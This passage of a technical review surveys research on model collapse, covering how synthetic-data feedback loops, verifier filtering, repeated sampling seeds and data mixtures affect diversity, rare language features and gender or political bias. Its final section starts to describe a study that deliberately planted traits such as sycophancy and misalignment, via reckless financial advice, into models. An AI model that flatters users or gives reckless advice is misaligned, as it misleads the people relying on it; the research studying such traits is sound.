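The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, which reduces its effect on the fitted weights by a factor of $i$ and its contribution to the squared error by a factor of $i^2$. The total squared error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, times that of the first model. After ten generations, it is 1.55 times the first model's if the batches accumulate, compared with 10 times if each batch replaces the last.

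Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a regime that discards the real data but enlarges the synthetic set in each generation to match the size of the accumulated set. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, reaching about 2.9 times its initial value after ten and rising without limit, so more synthetic data alone would not bound it. The bound for accumulated data seems fairly general, since Xu and colleagues report that Dey and Donoho extended it to exponential families in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

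The linear model resembles a data flywheel in that the inputs come from outside and the model supplies the answers. But its inputs are the same in every generation, so no kind of request can disappear, whereas in a real flywheel users who get bad answers may stop asking. The theorem also assumes that nobody filters the answers and that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it.

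Keeping old data prevents the error from growing indefinitely, but synthetic examples are still less useful than real ones. Suppose the regression has ten inputs and each generation adds 111 examples. After ten generations of accumulation, the expected error is about 17 times what 1,110 real examples would have given. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would produce. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

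### How much outside data is enough

Jangjoo and colleagues conclude in a 2026 *Physical Review Letters* study that a single outside example in each round can prevent collapse, even if the model generates unlimited data of its own. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the preprint, the benefit depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data.

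Preventing collapse here means only that the model does not become stuck. For a model that chooses between two answers, the formula above gives the distribution, over time, of how often it gives each one. Suppose both answers are equally common in reality and the model receives one real example per round. The share of its outputs that give either answer is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so in a fifth of rounds the model gives one of the two answers more than 90% of the time.

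Rare repairs are harder to preserve. If pivot tables make up 1% of real repairs and the model trains on one real repair per round, then about 89% of the time it will use them in fewer than one repair in 1,000. Unlike under pure replacement, they can always return, but users would seldom see them. Ten real repairs per round would keep a 50–50 choice reasonably balanced, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, but would be far too few to preserve a repair that is rare in the real data.

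A prior can also prevent collapse, but not in every model. Jangjoo and colleagues examine a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and find that with one common prior and no outside data it still shrinks to zero. Foffano's article for Marsili's institute, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, quotes Marsili as saying that many realistic applications already use regularisation. That may help explain why practical systems do not collapse as quickly as the simplest theory predicts. Regularisation would not make them faithful to the original data, since the prior then determines where they settle.

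Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a stronger result for a loop that receives a constant proportion of fresh real data. In each round, new real examples and new output from the latest model join all the earlier data. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of each new batch. Let $p$ describe how quickly the method learns from purely real data, with its error falling as $n^{-p}$ for $n$ examples. After $t$ rounds, the distance between the model and the true distribution is at most of order

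$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p$ and $\alpha$ are equal. Any positive share of real data is therefore enough for the model to approach the truth eventually.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. For a method with $p = 0.5$, if 60% of each new batch is real, the bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% is real, the number of rounds must increase 1,024-fold to halve the bound. This is an upper bound, so a particular model might learn faster, but the simulations by Wang and colleagues broadly matched the predicted rates.

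They also fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text and its own output. With no real text, the model's diversity fell almost to zero and its predictions of held-out text became steadily worse. With 10% real text, it kept most of its diversity and its predictions continued to improve. The test supports the general pattern but not the exact rate, which they could not measure on language.

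The theorem guarantees that the model converges to the distribution the outside data come from. Wang and colleagues prove that if those data have a fixed bias, the model converges to the biased distribution at the same rate. If developers gradually correct the bias, the model can approach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias shrinks. If a company draws all its fresh examples from its current customers, its model would therefore learn to represent those customers, including any imbalance between groups.

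Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They find that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight generally does not prevent collapse unless their share of the total weight also becomes negligible. The effect is worse for larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Ott reports that in this theory as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

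The two results make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the loop that Wang and colleagues study, the data comes from a model that keeps improving, so its errors shrink along with the model's. *Strong Model Collapse* analyzes a training set that grows while the proportion and quality of its synthetic data stay fixed. The difference affects even a simple average. Suppose benefit claims take 100 days on average, but synthetic records put the figure at 80. If 10% of the records are synthetic, the overall average approaches 98 days as the company collects more records. If the synthetic figure improves each time the model does, the overall average can approach 100.

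In the same example, the average settles at 99.98 days if 0.1% of the records are synthetic. No amount of further data will remove the last 0.02 days of error, but few claimants would notice. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data continues to reduce the error, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. Their results do not contradict each other, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. The pessimistic result, from Dohmatob and colleagues, is more relevant to a company that hopes to improve its model through many more rounds.

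### Why filtering weakens these guarantees

Most of these reassuring theorems assume that the model's output enters the next training set unfiltered. A data flywheel keeps only the answers that pass the verifier, so its errors are systematic. For the earlier example of two styles kept at rates of 90% and 60%, one can calculate how outside data and accumulation change the favoured style's share. The calculation assumes that the real data contain both styles equally and that each model reproduces its training data exactly.

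| Training data in each generation | Favoured style after five generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Newest filtered output only | 88% | 100% |
| 90% newest filtered output, 10% real data | 80% | 87% |
| Half newest filtered output, half real data | 59% | 59% |
| All data so far, with real data only at the start | 64% | 100% |

A constant supply of real data limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it. Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that mixing in reference data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution, while the average reward still rises above its starting value. In each round, the real data move the model back toward that distribution, and the verifier moves it away again.

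Accumulation works well for the first few generations but fails in the long run. Random errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and their squared effects add up as $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$, which has a finite sum. The verifier's effects all point in the same direction, so they add up more like $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which grows without limit. The drift is slow, however. Late in the process, halving the share of the less favoured style takes about eight times as many generations, and the accumulated data need roughly 200 generations to become as lopsided as the 10% mixture does at its limit.

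Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Their example is a hospital or bank that cannot share its records and has to judge synthetic data against its own small, unrepresentative sample. In each generation, the institution keeps the fraction of outputs closest to a fixed target and adds them to its earlier data. Without filtering, adding 100 examples per generation would preserve about 98% of the original variance on average, however long the loop ran. Filtering moves the mean to the target and reduces the variance to zero.

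The variance falls as a power of the number of generations, quickly at first and then more slowly. The proof assumes that the model starts fairly close to the target and that the target stays fixed, so it applies to a verifier with a single narrow target. A program that accepts any correct spreadsheet is less restrictive, and its users would lose mainly the solutions it wrongly rejects. A judge model that scores answers higher when they resemble a handful of examples is much closer to the case in the theorem. Qiao and colleagues note that a verifier with access to the whole real distribution would avoid the problem. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that even a model's checks on its own output can prevent collapse.

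### What changing the mixture can correct

None of these papers studies capability-guided data allocation, so what follows is an inference from their models. Suppose slice $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the training mixture, and a fraction $p_i(x)$ of the examples in that slice use method $x$. If the verifier keeps the method at a rate of $a_i(x)$, its next share within the slice is

$$p_i'(x) = \frac{p_i(x)\,a_i(x)}{\sum_y p_i(y)\,a_i(y)}.$$

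Reweighting corrects an imbalance between slices, while the drift inside each slice does not depend on the weight $w_i$. For example, raising spreadsheet repair from 10% to 35% of the mixture gives the next model more practice at spreadsheets, but the split between the two styles of repair still moves from 50–50 to 88–12 over five generations.

Allocation can slow the loss of rare methods if the larger share contains new examples. With 350 distinct repairs instead of 100, the chance of missing a method that the model uses in 1% of repairs falls from about 37% to 3%. Repeating the same 100 repairs would leave it at 37%. Examples from people or other models could also add methods that the current model never uses.

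Other models are a reliable source of training data only if they were themselves trained on a reliable source. Wu and colleagues represent a group of models as a network in which each connection shows which model learns from which. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns from any model that has no path back to natural data or another stable source. In one of their examples, a model learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on itself, and it still collapses. Collecting varied logs from several companies' models therefore isn't enough to make a flywheel safe.

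User requests bring real information into the logs, but they also count for less than they seem to, because with the training mask that *NeoHorse-1* describes, the model learns to write only its own answers. If every answer in the mixture came from earlier versions of the model, the share of real data in what it learns to imitate would be zero. Tool results and program tests still bring in outside information, mostly by determining which answers are kept, and this selection introduces the verifier's bias.

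Narrower slices can let developers see drift inside a slice as an imbalance between slices. Suppose they measure the two styles separately and apply the allocation rule from the earlier worked example, which averages a slice's share of the logs with its share of the failure rates. The styles have equal shares of the logs and failure rates of 10% and 40%, so the rule gives 35% of their combined places to the favoured style and 65% to the other. This more than reverses the effect of one round of filtering. The correction requires someone to suspect that the difference between the styles matters and to label it. It also assumes that the failures are real and not caused by an overly strict verifier.

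The same rule makes matters worse for tasks that nobody tests. Suppose Swahili requests make up 5% of the logs but belong to no tested slice. They contribute nothing to the measured failures, so the rule gives them half of 5%, or 2.5% of the mixture, and the rest of their share goes to slices with measured weaknesses. A developer could reserve a minimum share for unmeasured requests, as the broad coverage in *NeoHorse-1* may partly do, but this would preserve only the number of examples, and the model would still learn from any poor Swahili that the verifier accepts. Skills learned in other slices might improve the Swahili answers anyway. The theory cannot predict how often this happens, because its simple models treat each output separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

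## Experiments on repeated training: what is lost

Because a language model's tasks share parameters, training it on its own spreadsheet repairs may also change its Swahili. Researchers have to measure such effects by repeatedly training models on their own output. Most have used a very simple loop, with no user requests, tool results or deliberate changes to the data mixture. These experiments can show which rare content and how much variety a model loses when it reuses its output without selection, but not whether user requests, program tests or extra weight on weak slices would restore what was lost or add a bias of their own.

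### The first experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the problem. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset, then trained each new version on text from the previous one (DailyAI, *AI models face collapse when trained on AI-generated data, study finds*, 2024). In the best-known example, they started with a passage about church architecture, and after nine further generations the model just repeated a phrase about black-tailed jackrabbits (Popular Science, *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage*).

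One garbled passage does not show how often the models failed. More generally, the paper reports that the tails of the original distribution disappear and that the defects are irreversible. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models first lose variance and do worse on minority data, and break down fully only at a late stage. The defects are irreversible only inside the loop, since a developer who still has the original articles can train on them again. Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with some of the original data retained, which limited the damage.

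Alemohammad and colleagues had studied image generators a year earlier, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They compared loops that used no real images after the first generation, loops that reused a fixed set of real images, and loops that added new real images in every generation. The disputed graph of an image generator's error, described earlier, comes from this work. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that collapse typically appears within a few generations unless each round brings in enough fresh data. Reusing a fixed set of real images does not meet that condition.

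### Why the regime decides the result

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested three kinds of model that Shumailov and colleagues had used, each under both the replace and the accumulate regime. For bell curves, the variance fell towards zero under replacement. Under accumulation, it settled at a level they could calculate, on average about 84% of the original even if each generation adds only ten numbers.

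Their second kind of model shows why the regime matters so much. Kernel density estimation places a small bump over every data point and adds up the bumps to get a smooth curve. A new point drawn from this curve lies near an old point but not exactly on it, so every generation blurs the data a little. If each bump has variance $h^2$, replacing the data adds $h^2$ per generation, and the hundredth model has an extra variance of about $100h^2$. Under accumulation, most of the points come from earlier and less blurred generations. The extra variance is then

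$$h^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 5.2\,h^2.$$

In the experiments, the loss on real data rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. The sum above still grows without limit, though very slowly, and Kazdan and colleagues note that the simplest version of the method may diverge unless one adjusts the width of the bumps. A little blur can also help, as on some datasets where the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones and the model predicted new real data better than one trained on real data alone.

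In the third test, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers from Nvidia. They ran the loop for ten generations, each producing about 12,500 examples. The loss on the original test data rose under replacement at all three sizes, while accumulation avoided the collapse.

Accumulation takes more and more compute, because the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. The researchers also tested the accumulate-subsample regime, which avoids this by keeping each training set the same size. For the tenth model, the three regimes compare as follows.

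| Regime | Training examples | Original examples among them | Loss on real data over the generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 12,500 | 0 | Typically keeps rising |
| Accumulate | 125,000 | 12,500 | Stays bounded |
| Accumulate-subsample | 12,500 | about 1,250 | Rises more slowly than under replacement, then usually levels off above accumulation |

The same order appeared in two further settings, linear regression and the pretraining of small models on children's stories. The amount of data does not explain it, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried their enlarged, wholly synthetic training set on language models, and the loss still rose from generation to generation. The regimes differ in how much each new model still learns from the original data. Under accumulate-subsample, the number of original examples keeps shrinking, to about 125 by the hundredth generation, so the loss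 may not level off for good. In a simulation in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, the error seemed to stabilise, but Dey and Donoho could not tell whether it converged or kept growing slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of original examples matters more than their share. They generated 55,000 usable answers with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and trained the model on many mixtures of original and synthetic examples. Taken separately, the number of original examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss and their share explained 34%, and both effects were statistically significant. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding a small number of synthetic ones lowered the loss, and the best number to add was also around 1,024. With more original examples, adding synthetic ones almost always did harm. In that case, a purely original dataset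 could be more useful than a mixed one with ten times as many original examples.

A company that adds the same number of generated examples to each of its weak slices could therefore help a slice with 200 original examples and harm one with 5,000. The threshold may well differ for other tasks, since the experiment covered one round of training on one dataset.

### How a repeated seed speeds up collapse

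The theory of these loops assumes that each generation's text is a fresh random sample. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that a widely used program can violate this assumption and make a loop collapse within three generations.

A computer generates random numbers from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. vLLM, a program that runs a language model on many requests at once, uses random numbers to choose each token. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, it draws a number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution, then outputs the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for $v$. This selects each token $v$ with probability $p_v$, so any single text is a fair sample from the model.

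If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, however, every request uses the same random draws at each position. A token with a very small draw is then chosen in many unrelated texts. In one such batch, StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, wrote "in" at the same position in 262 of 800 texts, when about five would have been normal.

If the developer uses the same seed for the next generation, the same tokens win again, and training has now made them more probable. A token with probability $p$ and draw $x$ wins with a chance of

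$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 5% and a draw of about 0.051, at the edge of the lowest 5% of draws. It wins in about 38% of the texts. If training moves the model halfway from 5% to 38%, the token's new probability is 21%. If the draw stays the same, the probability rises to 52% in the next generation and 74% in the one after that. With a new draw each time, the token would on average win as often as its current probability implies, so its probability would not tend to rise.

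A repeated seed thus turns random sampling errors into a steady push, much like a verifier's preferences, except that the direction is arbitrary.

Liu and Han tested this on eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a simple filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. They measured variety mainly by the share of four-word sequences that were unique. With one seed for everything, this share fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third generation in seven of the eight models. With a separate seed for each request, it ended at 0.98 or above in all seven. The eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost very little variety in either case.

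To separate the two effects of a repeated seed, Liu and Han ran two of the models under four rules. The table gives the share of unique sequences in the third generation.

| One seed for the whole batch? | Same seeds in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

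The fast collapse requires both conditions. Changing the shared seed in every generation mostly prevents it, but some risk remains. In Minitron-4B, one phrase still jumped to 30% of the texts in the eighth generation.

The repeated phrases are nonsense. In StableLM-2-1.6B, "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before any training, in 16 after one generation, in 577 after two and in all 800 after three. By then the model itself had become prone to repetition. When Liu and Han gave the third-generation model a separate seed for each request, the share of unique sequences recovered to 0.82, but the dominant phrase still opened 46% of the texts.

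At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, the repeated seed made no noticeable difference over six generations. StableLM-2-1.6B still lost variety slowly with separate seeds, from 0.991 to 0.916, so a fair sampler does not prevent this loss.

At the higher temperature, using separate seeds kept the wording varied, but the text did not always remain coherent. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose by between a third and about 100%. The other three became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of brackets and other symbols. Measuring variety alone would have missed this failure, because the nonsense varied enough that 99.6% of the model's sequences were unique.

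The finding also bears on Kazdan and colleagues' work. Their published script for Gemma 2 27B sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one shared seed. Liu and Han ran this kind of call with a small substitute model and got the same 64 texts back for every prompt. In one of the released datasets, only 907 of 12,531 texts are distinct, and three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times.

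Liu and Han did not re-examine the paper's conclusions. The dataset comes from an accumulation run. So many copies would more likely have raised the loss in that run than lowered it, so copying probably does not explain why accumulation looked stable. If the replacement runs used the same script, the copying may have exaggerated their collapse. The regimes rank in the same order for bell curves, kernel density estimation and linear regression, none of which needs vLLM, so the main conclusion probably holds. The size of the gap between regimes for the large language model is less certain.

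Most of Liu and Han's own runs also lasted only three generations, with a single run for each combination of model and rule. They did not check whether repeated seeds caused other fast collapses in the literature, so the jackrabbit example remains unexplained. Giving each request its own seed, or setting none, avoids the problem because vLLM then samples the requests independently. The risk is therefore greatest when a company generates synthetic examples in bulk with a fixed seed, and smaller when it logs ordinary, unseeded requests.

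### Which parts of language go first

A training loop loses some features of language faster than others. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked which features disappear and in what order. They start from the idea that iterated learning drifts towards the prior. Human languages may have become regular in this way, as each generation of speakers passed on the patterns that were easiest to learn.

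The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the next was a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned only on those passages, so any change comes from the data. They ran each condition five times with different seeds.

Guo and colleagues measured grammatical variety by counting 50 types of sentence construction and calculating the entropy of their frequencies, which is high when a text uses many types evenly. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of constructions retained 32% of their original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The pattern closely matched a curve from earlier research on how people regularise language.

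Constructions whose use depends on context disappeared first, after 4.2 generations on average. Examples are "It was December that the sum left out", which stresses one element by contrast, "That formula, I never trusted it", and rhetorical questions. Passives and comparatives, which the researchers classify as morphological, lasted 6.1 generations, and basic patterns such as a verb with a simple object lasted 8.7. Guo and colleagues suggest that language models are better at grammatical form than at using language for a purpose. Frequency may explain much of the order without that theory, since more common constructions tended to survive longer (a correlation of 0.73).

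Verbs became more regular. The share of regular forms in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and it also rose in German and Turkish. The models replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth. Errors like "wringed" are a small annoyance for users, but a loop that removes rare verb forms could plausibly also remove rare technical terms or unusual but correct methods, though this experiment did not test for that.

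Guo and colleagues count a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as further evidence of narrowing. The exponent measures how steeply word frequency declines from the most common word to the rarest. A lower value by itself would suggest that words are used more evenly, so this measure is less convincing than the direct counts.

One feature, compositional systematicity, improved before it declined. It is the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, "The cook gave a menu to the guest" and "The firm sent a bill to the client" both describe a transfer and use the same pattern. The researchers measured the correlation between distance in meaning and distance in structure across many pairs of sentences. For LLaMA-2, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The model's accuracy on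 COGS, a test of how well it interprets new combinations of familiar words, followed the same course, rising from 0.34 to 0.39 and then falling to 0.21.

To test whether the early rise came only from the loop removing irregularities in web text, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The correlation began at 0.52, rose to 0.54 by the third generation and ended at 0.33. The rise was small, but it is hard to attribute to removing irregularities because the grammar was already regular. Their explanation is that repeated learning first favours consistent patterns because they are easy to pass on, then keeps simplifying them until they no longer distinguish between meanings.

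A developer who judged the loop by its first three generations would have seen a higher score on COGS, although irregular verb forms had already declined by 11%. The timing of the peak depended on the settings. It came in the second generation at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at 1.0. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, it came in the first or second.

Guo and colleagues also tested a filter, which makes theirs the closest of these experiments to a loop with a verifier. In one condition, they kept a random 70% of the passages. In another, they kept the 70% that LLaMA-2-13B scored highest on three tests: whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. After ten generations, systematicity was 0.33 with the random filter, about the same as with no filter, and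 0.48 with the quality filter. A check with an evaluator from a different model family confirmed the effect. Since LLaMA-2-13B was larger than the models in the loop and was never trained on their output, it also provided outside judgement, which a model scoring its own output would lack.

Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with the quality filter, compared with 43% without it. Readers can easily understand "wringed", so a test of whether a passage communicates its content only weakly favors "wrung".

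## Experiments on whether existing biases grow

A loop that slowly drops irregular verbs might also strengthen biases a model already has. Researchers test this by measuring a bias before and after several rounds of the loop. Gender stereotypes grew in several of these experiments, while personality traits that researchers had planted in a model mostly faded or stayed the same.

### Reproducing an imbalance or exaggerating it

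Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, modelled a system much like a data flywheel. People use a model, its outputs join the available data, and the developer trains the next model on everything collected so far. In their example, the model tags photographs. In each round, people tag $m$ new photos by hand and accept the model's tags for another $k$.

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of hospital staff, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and the two look the same in the pictures. A model that always outputs the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the share of nurses in the dataset rises from 67% towards 93%. A model that draws each label at random, in the proportions it has learned, keeps the share at about 67%. The random labels are correct only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the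 first model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the model that exaggerates the imbalance.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias of its models' outputs differs from the bias of their training data by no more than a small amount $\delta$. This has to hold for any labelling of the same kind of inputs, because the labels change from round to round. If it does, and if $\delta$ does not grow as data accumulate, the model's bias never moves further from that of the original human data than

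$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The factor comes from a short calculation. Let $r = k/(m+k)$ be the model's share of the new labels, and let $a$ be the model's excess bias once the loop has settled. The dataset then has an excess of $ra$, and the next model adds at most $\delta$ to that, so in the worst case $a = ra + \delta$, which gives $a = \delta/(1-r)$. The limit is $2\delta$ if the model supplies half of the new labels and $5\delta$ if it supplies 80%, and there is no limit if there are no new human labels.

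The bias in image classifiers stayed well within the bound. Half of the pictures showed dogs, and the rest were spread over nine other classes. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 percentage points when people supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. Accuracy improved in both cases. Although the classifier outputs only its top label, it behaved much like a sampler. Networks that fit their training examples very closely tend to do this because their predictions roughly reproduce the mix of labels in the data when they cannot distinguish similar cases. The bias grew more when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, as in the accumulate-subsample regime.

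Gender stereotypes were far less stable. Taori and Hashimoto tested them on imSitu, a collection of pictures of everyday activities in which the model has to name the activity and the people or things involved. They looked at activities in which women made up 60 to 80% of the people, with an average of about 70%. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities as female. After 16 rounds, this share was 97% when people supplied a fifth of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled female fell below 10%. With $\delta$ at 20 points, the bound allows for 170% women, so it is useless here.

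Most of that exaggeration came before the feedback loop began. The first model, trained only on human labels, already added 20 points, while 16 rounds of feedback added at most another 7. Experiments of this kind mix a one-off effect of training with growth across generations, and the two need different remedies.

For text, the outcome depended on the method used to generate it. The researchers had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences from the web, and its outputs made up 80% of each round's new examples. With nucleus sampling, which draws tokens at random but ignores the least likely ones, the average number of quotation marks per text rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the theoretical bound. Toxicity did not increase under either method. Under beam search,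 the share of toxic outputs fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, even though 23% of the human texts were toxic. A loop can therefore also amplify a model's tendency to produce less toxic text than its data contains.

Deliberately overfitting the model cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, as the theory predicts for a model that behaves like a sampler. Overfitting is therefore a good way to test the explanation, but it is a poor remedy because it also raised the perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599.

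Most chat assistants sample their tokens at random, which favours stability. But the bound assumes that the model does not influence which inputs arrive and that nobody selects among its outputs. Even a perfectly calibrated model would drift if a verifier kept a larger share of its "nurse" labels than of its "doctor" labels.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) also simulated the departure of badly served users. They drew the real examples for each new classifier in proportions set by the previous classifier's predictions, so a group that often received the negative label appeared mostly with that label in the next dataset. In an experiment on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. They also found that unfairness could develop from initially unbiased data. Training on batches that represented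 every group reduced the harm.

### Gender gaps in synthetic biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote replacement biographies, and they trained the next version on those.

Proskurina and colleagues generated the texts in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In few-shot generation, the prompt contained three real biographies and the model wrote a new one. With each method, they compared a loop that restarted from the same initial weights in every round with one that continued from the previous round's weights. Both loops replaced the synthetic texts in every round. A control group of models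 kept training on the human biographies.

To measure bias, the researchers showed the model a real biography and two professions, such as nurse and physician, and checked whether it picked the right one. If $a_{c,\text{men}}$ and $a_{c,\text{women}}$ are the accuracies for men and women in profession $c$, the overall gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(a_{c,\text{men}} - a_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}.$$

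Squaring prevents an advantage for men in one profession from cancelling an advantage for women in another. The table gives this gap in percentage points. Its last row gives the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing scores about 25 on this test, and the model scored 42.1 at the start.

| Further rounds | Human text only | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued |
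|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 17.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Final MMLU | 34.6 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 24.6 |

The gap was above its starting value in all 20 rounds of synthetic training and below it in every further round of human training. This is fairly good evidence that the synthetic text, and not just more training, widened the gap. The evidence that the gap keeps growing is weaker. It grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round. Over the next four rounds, it grew by another 0.4 and 2.5 points in the two restarted loops and by 3.5 in the seeded loop that continued, but shrank by 2.9 in the few-shot loop that continued.

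That last decrease came from a loss of ability, not an improvement in fairness. By then the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge, and its accuracy on the professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. For attorneys, men's advantage rose from 20.5 points to 43.8 and then dropped to 0.2, because a model that can no longer recognise a profession makes the same errors for everyone.

In the seeded loop that continued, men's advantage among attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points. The alternative answer for attorneys was paralegal, so the model became more likely to mistake a female attorney for a paralegal. Women's advantage among nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that recursive training reinforces associations already present in the data. These two professions fit that conclusion well, but others do not. The gap for pastors started high and hardly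 changed, and the gap for rappers shrank from 15.3 to 5.3 points. Filmmakers began with almost no gap and ended with one of 28.7 points in women's favour. The researchers also list interior designers and software engineers among the amplified cases, but the gap for interior designers shrank, and the gap for software engineers changed direction while staying at about 5 points.

Some of this movement is probably noise. In the seeded loop that restarted, women's advantage among nurses was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points in successive rounds. Each loop ran only once, so nobody knows how much the overall gap would vary between repetitions.

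Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On SoFA, a test of how strongly the model links stereotypes to gender, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the seeded loop that continued. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares a stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical alternative, the model preferred the stereotype 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end. The gap in how well the model predicted each gender's biographies grew, but it grew nearly as much in the human-only control.

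Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, partly because perplexity kept improving while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training texts, and model-written biographies are more predictable than human ones, so lower perplexity did not mean a better model. The MMLU scores support their claim better. After one seeded round with continued weights, the gap had risen by 2.7 points and MMLU had fallen by only 0.2, too little to alert a developer who tested only general knowledge.

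### Traits planted on purpose

Political bias can grow in a similar way. In *Bias Amplification* (2025), Ze Wang, Zekun Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written, and its bias increased. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues asked whether this holds for other tendencies and for newer and larger models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

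Roe and colleagues planted one of seven traits in a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- superstitious optimism about luck
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, which they planted in chat models with examples of reckless financial advice

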